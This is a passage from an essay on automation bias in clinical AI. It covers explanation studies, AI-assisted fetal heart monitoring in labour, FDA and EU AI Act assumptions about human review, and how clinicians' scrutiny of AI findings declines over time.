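Explanations can fail to prevent over-reliance, even though a clinician who knows why the AI gave an answer should be able to tell when it is wrong. In the food experiment, when the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice and explanation immediately did far worse than people who had no AI. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so participants could have noticed that one was missing, but most did not look for it.

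Research on chest X-rays is more favourable. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on image features than with explanations based on a typical example. It also cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly.

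Chen and colleagues found the opposite about format in a study of everyday tasks, where examples worked better than features. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the explanations in the two studies differed in more than their type. The X-ray explanation highlighted one region of the image, which showed people where to look. In Chen's study, people saw several examples together with whether the AI had been right about each, which gave them a sense of its track record. An explanation's usefulness may depend on whether it contains something new that the person can use.

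In the invented labour, "baseline up from 125 to 150" is a good explanation because the midwife can confirm it on the trace and knows what it means. If the sensor had slipped and recorded the mother's heart rate instead, the midwife could discover that too. The midwife can't check "decelerative capacity is high" by eye, and can't check a coloured patch over the last ten minutes of trace either, unless the problem there is visible. Explanations that the midwife can't check can still make the score seem better supported.

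An explanation that clinicians can check will still fail if they do not check it properly. The dermatologists who accepted wrong answers from a language model had read the passages it cited. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, biased models misled clinicians despite visual explanations. A critique may work better because it gives clinicians a reason to doubt their own plan, whereas an explanation of the AI's answer gives them reasons to agree with it. No experiment described here has compared the two directly.

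### Decisions due in minutes

All these designs take time, and some emergencies in labour leave very little. Suppose the baby's heart rate suddenly falls to 80 beats a minute and stays there for three minutes. The midwife should already be calling for help. A compulsory 30-second delay would be dangerous, as would an alarm that waited for the midwife to record a judgement, particularly if the midwife was in another room. With a table of evidence, staff would be reading when they should be moving the woman onto her side.

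Of these designs, critiquing suits such a moment best, but only if nobody has to type. If the monitor were connected to the drip, it could display "contraction drug still running". Staff could read and check that in a second, and stopping the drug may help the baby. They can record their individual judgements afterwards, during the review.

The slower designs fit the hourly assessment better. The midwife already has to classify the trace at that point, and the colleague who provides "fresh eyes" could record a judgement before seeing either the midwife's or the software's. If this added a minute and a half, as it did in the trial with GPT-4, ten assessments in a labour would take an extra 15 minutes. A ward that is short of midwives may not have that time. But the missed rise in the invented labour developed over four hours, so finding it at an hourly review would give the obstetrician time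 to act before an emergency.

Participants in the experiments described above worked through pictures or written cases, and no real patient was waiting for their answers. None of the experiments tested a design in an unfolding emergency.

### What the law assumes about human review

To qualify for the US exemption from device regulation, software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. In its guidance on the exemption, reissued on January 29, 2026, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also give relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or corrupted data.

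The FDA says software for urgent decisions fails this test because clinicians are unlikely to have time for such a review. Its definition of automation bias also covers failing to act because no prompt appeared. It cites one 2004 conference paper for its claim that urgency makes automation bias worse.

AI-driven CTG would probably fall outside the exemption anyway, because it analyses a signal. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a recorded briefing for industry, officials distinguished a single measurement, such as a pulse taken at an appointment, from a continuous signal. One of the guidance's examples of software that remains a medical device predicts deaths in hospital from near real-time measurements so that staff can respond immediately. Software that reads a fetal heart trace seems very similar, though the example does not mention CTG. If so, its developer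 could not avoid FDA oversight by arguing that a clinician will check the output, though the software would not be banned.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias. The requirement does not yet apply. An amendment that came into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Those products include medical devices, so the later date would probably apply to high-risk CTG software.

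Both laws assume that clinicians can guard against an AI's mistakes, which experiments suggest is difficult. Knowing about automation bias does not reliably prevent it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* reports that clinicians in an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway. The chest X-ray and dermatology experiments also suggest that neither a warning nor a chance to review the basis for advice reliably protects clinicians from an AI's mistakes.

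Clinicians who review carefully in the first month may not still do so in the second year. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, the AI or its use may have improved, or they may have stopped looking as carefully. The rate of agreement alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

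Radiologists also differed from one another, even with the same rules and software. Some rejected half the clots the AI reported, while others accepted nearly all of them. Unless their patients were very different, some radiologists must have relied on the AI too much or too little.

The FDA says that some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation. Regulators could get better evidence by asking developers to include wrong recommendations in these tests, which would show whether clinicians can recognise errors as well as understand the screen. Repeating the tests after a year of ordinary use would show whether clinicians can still recognise the errors.
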